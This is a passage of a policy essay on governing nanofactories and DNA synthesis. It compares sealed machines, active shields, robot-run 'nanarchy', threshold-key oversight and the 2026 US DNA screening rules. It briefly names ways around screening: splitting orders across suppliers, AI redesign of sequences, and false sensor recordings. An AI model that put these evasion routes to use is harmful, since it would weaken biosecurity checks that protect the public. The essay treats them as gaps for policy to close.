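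For nanotechnology, he suggested licences for the riskiest work, export controls, professional ethics and safety features inside the machines. A machine that could copy itself might stop after a fixed number of generations, for example, and keep a record of any change to its software. The Foresight Institute had already drafted similar guidelines, under which no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in the wild and developers should be able to trace any that existed.

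These rules would do little about the pistol. A professional code might stop an engineer from selling unlocked machines, but no one would be watching the household. Police would probably learn about the pistol only after someone sold it or fired it. Reynolds acknowledged that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse rather than accidents, yet in his favourite example, scientists succeeded in preventing accidents that they already wanted to avoid.

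He also gave two warnings that apply to every design here. Very strict rules can leave people less protected because officials avoid issuing or enforcing them. By 1990, for example, the American workplace safety agency had controlled only ten of the many toxic substances that workers encounter. Rules that apply only to new products also encourage people to keep old ones, as strict pollution standards for new cars did. An owner whose old nanofactory could make anything would have little reason to replace it with a sealed one.

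One of his safety features could guard against smuggling as well as accidents. He suggested that replicators might depend on elements not found in nature, so that an escaped one could not multiply. Suppose every new nanofactory needed one gram of a rare element that only a few licensed suppliers sold. The owners of 50 unlocked machines would need 50 tonnes of it to make 50 million more. Officials could monitor the suppliers instead of households, although an engineer might eventually design a nanofactory that did not need the element.

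### Shields that watch each other

If a government can never control every machine, it might instead try to stop the dangerous things people make with them. Drexler proposed automated active shields for this purpose. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* develops the idea into a system with no single owner.

The chapter describes two traps. One is "small kills all", in which a few people gain the means to destroy everyone. The other is a world government strong enough to prevent this, which would become a single point of failure. Such a government would attract the people who most wanted power, and even good leaders could be overthrown or blackmailed. If it destroyed itself, it could destroy civilisation too.

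To guard against both a failed state and an all-powerful one, several countries or organisations would each run part of the shield. Sensors would monitor dangerous technologies but encrypt what they recorded. The system would reveal information only when it detected something on a list that everyone had agreed on beforehand. A bomb-sniffing dog similarly alerts its handler to explosives without revealing what else is in a bag. Robots would then stop any attack. If one operator used its robots illegitimately, the others would act together against it.

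ThinThread, a prototype at the US National Security Agency, was a simple version of monitoring that limits the state's power. It kept people's data encrypted until a judge found probable cause to link them to a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections. Encrypting the data was easier than ensuring that the protection lasted, because the agency could choose whether to keep it.

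Cryptography has improved a great deal since then. With a zero-knowledge proof, a computer can prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operator might prove that its sensors had followed the agreed rules without showing anyone the recordings. But the proof would cover only what the system was supposed to do with the data, so the other operators would have no evidence if one secretly made a second copy. A robot attack is much harder to hide, so operators could police each other's violence better than each other's spying.

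Sensors can also be wrong or be deliberately fooled. If someone fed a false recording into the system, the encryption would protect it just as it protects real ones. The system's scope could also easily expand. An agreement to look for engineered diseases might later cover pistols, then unlicensed medicines, and the same robots could enforce each addition.

Mutual policing works only if no operator is too strong. Among five equal operators, one that broke the rules would face four others. If two of the four joined it, the rule-breakers would have the majority. If a single country had more robots than everyone else combined, the others could do little to stop it.

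Starting the system would be dangerous too, because once the first country began building its part, rivals might attack before that part was ready. The Foresight Institute chapter offers no simple answer to this, and it describes a great fear that "an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". Its case for trying anyway is that governments will automate surveillance and enforcement regardless, with fewer safeguards. That may be true, but it is a better argument for adding safeguards to the systems governments are already building than for building a worldwide one.

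### Nanarchy

Some writers would remove the operators altogether. *Nanotechnology Glossary N* (2008) credits the computer scientist Mark Miller with the word "nanarchy", meaning automatic law enforcement by robots or nanomachines without any human control. (The same glossary defines a "nanarchist" as someone who gets around government control to use nanotechnology.) *Nanarchy* (Miller, 2001) describes machines that would enforce certain policies and prevent people from overthrowing them or changing their programming outside permitted channels.

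Nanarchy would leave no ruler to bribe, frighten or replace, and no official would have to learn anything about anyone. If its only rule were a ban on building self-copying weapons, its machines would destroy those weapons and leave everything else alone, including our pistol.

The people who wrote the rules would have immense power, but they could use it only at the start and would have to foresee every case. For example, a rule against self-copying weapons would have to distinguish them from medical devices that multiply in the body to fight cancer. A court can admit a mistake, but a nanarchy would repeat it for as long as the machines lasted, unless the permitted channels allowed corrections. Whoever controlled those channels would then be a ruler.

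Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that good results wouldn't be enough to justify rule by machines. Rost sets six conditions for acceptable authority and applies them to a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, which fails four for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting what the AI may decide and by helping the system survive shocks. They could not fix the other two, which are that citizens would be unable to follow the AI's reasons and would have no effective way to challenge a ruler so much more capable than they were.

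The second objection draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as living without anyone who has the capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily. Even a kind master has that capacity. Rost is writing about an extremely intelligent ruler. A nanarchy with three short rules would do better than such a ruler on the first objection, because anyone could read the rules, but worse on the second. A superintelligent AI might listen to people who object, while a nanarchy's purpose is to resist people who want to change it.

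### Limits inside the government

Bullock and colleagues would keep elected governments in charge but change how they work. They recommend technology that protects people's privacy from AI surveillance, AI systems whose decisions people can inspect, and agencies in which AI does much of the work while human officials remain responsible. They also want governments to anticipate how new technology could go wrong, try out rules on a small scale, and revise them as they learn.

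The design of these agencies would also have to keep control from passing to a small group at the centre. Bullock and colleagues offer mostly general remedies, however, and don't explain how to share control over a particular machine. Cryptography offers one way to do it.

Suppose each nanofactory keeps an encrypted record of what it makes, and software inside it sends an alert if the owner requests something that looks like a weapon. The alert contains no name. To read the record, the police need keys from some of five bodies, such as a court, a privacy regulator and a committee of the legislature. If each body independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the number of keys required makes a large difference:

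| Keys required | Chance that corrupt bodies can open any record | Chance that corrupt bodies can block every investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 1 in 3 million |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 3 million | 23% |

Requiring only one of the five keys makes spying easy, and requiring all five lets a single corrupt body protect criminals. Requiring three makes both failures unlikely. This is a small example of the narrow corridor between a failed state and an all-powerful one, and here a government can at least calculate the risk of each failure. But the calculation assumes that the five bodies are independent, and a president who appointed all their heads could defeat the safeguard with one corrupt decision.

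Key-holders would also have to use their judgement. The Foresight Institute chapter criticizes the secret court overseeing American intelligence for approving almost every request it received. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the judges failed to examine requests carefully, since agencies may submit only strong cases. Still, if each alert took a key-holder an hour to examine properly and 1,000 arrived every day, most would get only a quick look.

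Flexible rules have a similar weakness, because a government that can quickly restrict a newly discovered weapon can also quickly restrict a new kind of camera. Expiry dates would help by making officials justify each emergency rule again to keep it, rather than leaving it in force until someone else repeals it.

### One pistol, four designs

The table shows how each design would handle the request for a pistol. Nanarchy has its own row because its entries differ from those for the shields it resembles.

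| Design | Who learns of the request? | Who can stop it? | Who could abuse the system? | What if the machine is unlocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed nanofactory | The central authority, if machines report refusals | The machine itself | Whoever controls the list of approved designs | The owner escapes the system completely |
| Civilian regulation | Probably nobody until the pistol turns up | Police, afterwards | Licensing officials, or companies that influence the rules | Little changes, since nobody was watching |
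| Active shields | The operators, if pistols are on the agreed list | Robots | An operator that keeps secret copies, or a majority acting together | Outside sensors may still notice |
| Nanarchy | Nobody | Robots, if a rule covers pistols | Whoever wrote the rules | Robots may still notice |
| Limited government | Key-holders, after an alert | Police with enough keys | Any three corrupt key-holders | No alert arrives, so police need other evidence |

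Even fifty unlocked machines could make 438,000 pistols a year if each machine made one kilogram of goods an hour, as Freitas's would, and a pistol weighed a kilogram. That is about 16 times the number of privately made guns that American police reported from crimes in 2023. Selling so many would require a large network of dealers, and ordinary police work could find some of the dealers.

The result would be much worse if the machines could copy themselves. If each copy took ten hours, 50 machines could become 50 million in a little over eight days, provided their owners had the materials and space for them. One unlocked machine in a million would then be enough to defeat the system of approved designs. A lock that stops machines from copying themselves is therefore far more important than one that stops them from making pistols. The rare-element requirement would be more important still,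 because it would keep working after the lock failed.

Even one unlocked machine might be too many if it could make a weapon that kills millions. Only the shields and nanarchy might stop its owner from the outside, but their failure would also do the most damage. A flaw in the shield could arm its operators against everyone, whereas a flawed household machine arms one household.

### The DNA machine that asks permission

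Governments already have to decide who may use small programmable machines to make dangerous things. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies or make it themselves on a benchtop synthesiser. In 2002 researchers built infectious polio virus from DNA they had bought over the internet.

Many suppliers check their orders for this reason. They compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and if they find a match, they ask who the customer is and why they want it. For years this was voluntary in the United States. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, asks the government to regulate his own industry. Checking orders costs money and sometimes means refusing a sale, which a less careful competitor may then make. This weakens Reynolds's case for professional self-regulation, because the example he admired, Asilomar,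 came from the same field. Asilomar worked among scientists who knew each other, but strangers now order DNA online.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy DNA and synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

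Its rule for synthesisers closely resembles the sealed nanofactory. A new machine must refuse any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening services by trying to fool them. The services will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

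Far more than one in a million cases fall outside the policy. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that synthesisers already in use are also exempt, although the government encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could order short pieces from several suppliers, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that people can modify organisms without making DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new duties.

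AI creates another gap because, as Gammack notes, it can redesign a sequence to keep a dangerous function without resembling anything in the databases. NIST could update its list, but a list of known dangers will always be weakest against new ones. The sealed nanofactory avoids this problem by accepting only approved designs. DNA suppliers can't easily do the same, because biologists often need sequences that nobody has made before.

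Congress could extend screening to all gene synthesis providers. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would direct the Commerce Department to require it. A second bill is before the House, and neither had passed by mid-November. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

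An American law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders would not cover foreign suppliers' sales outside the United States. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%. Even if 99 of 100 suppliers screened their orders, an attacker would look for the one that didn't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that screening could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to meet American standards to sell in the United States. This would give large exporters a reason to comply, but not small suppliers with only local customers.

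Screening also carries less risk of tyranny than the sealed nanofactory. Few people need custom DNA, so officials learn little about ordinary lives from watching who buys it. Companies worry about revealing their research, but privacy technology can help. SecureDNA, a free screening service that Esvelt helped found, checks encrypted orders without reading them. Screening would become more threatening if household machines made everything and a government screened all their products.

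### Measures that suit either forecast

A government has to choose its safeguards before it knows whether the state will end up too weak or too strong. Suppose a measure would prevent an amount of harm B if the state became too weak, and cause an amount of harm C if it became too strong. If p is the chance that weakness turns out to be the problem, and 1 − p the chance that excessive strength does, the measure is worth having when:

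p > C/(B + C)

If C is four times B, the government should be more than 80% sure that weakness is the danger. If C is close to zero, the government hardly needs a forecast. Nobody can measure B and C accurately, but people can often tell which is much larger.

Some protective measures give the state little extra power over people. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would save lives in an epidemic without surveillance of possible attackers. Fixing vulnerable software also protects people without surveillance. Limits on self-copying machines do little to help a tyrant, provided that people can still get ordinary machines, and controls on a few rare ingredients reveal little about how anyone lives.

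A few measures would help under either forecast. The Foresight Institute chapter proposes that every automated system able to kill people should carry a recorder, and that the public should eventually see the footage. It would allow a 20-year delay at first, with the aim of shortening it later. Recordings would make it harder for a strong government to hide abuses, and would help a weak one find out which machines had failed. Footage released after 20 years would come too late to stop a coup, so judges or legislators would need to see it much sooner. Key-holders have similar advantages, as long as they stay independent.

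Other measures depend on a single forecast being right. A central authority that approves every product, a system like Bostrom's wearable tag, robot enforcers and military monopolies are reasonably safe only if the government remains accountable. Unbreakable privacy and unlocked machines for everyone carry the opposite risk. They would protect people from a despot but leave them exposed if small groups could easily make weapons capable of mass killing. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology to counter state surveillance, which would be less risky if courts could still open a record with several keys.

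DNA screening falls between these groups. It is worth having under either forecast as long as the list covers only pathogens and toxins, but its C rises with every ordinary product that officials add. Publishing the list's categories would let outsiders notice such additions, even if the dangerous sequences had to stay secret.

How easily people can undo a measure also matters, because the forecast may be wrong. A nanarchy would be the hardest to undo, and a worldwide shield could be nearly as hard once its operators depended on it. The White House policy on DNA is the easiest, since it calls for a review at least every four years and a new president can change it at any time. NTI regards that as a weakness and wants a permanent law. Congress could give screening a firmer basis and still limit the danger by passing a law that covers every DNA supplier and requires a new vote before anyone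 uses the system to control other goods.
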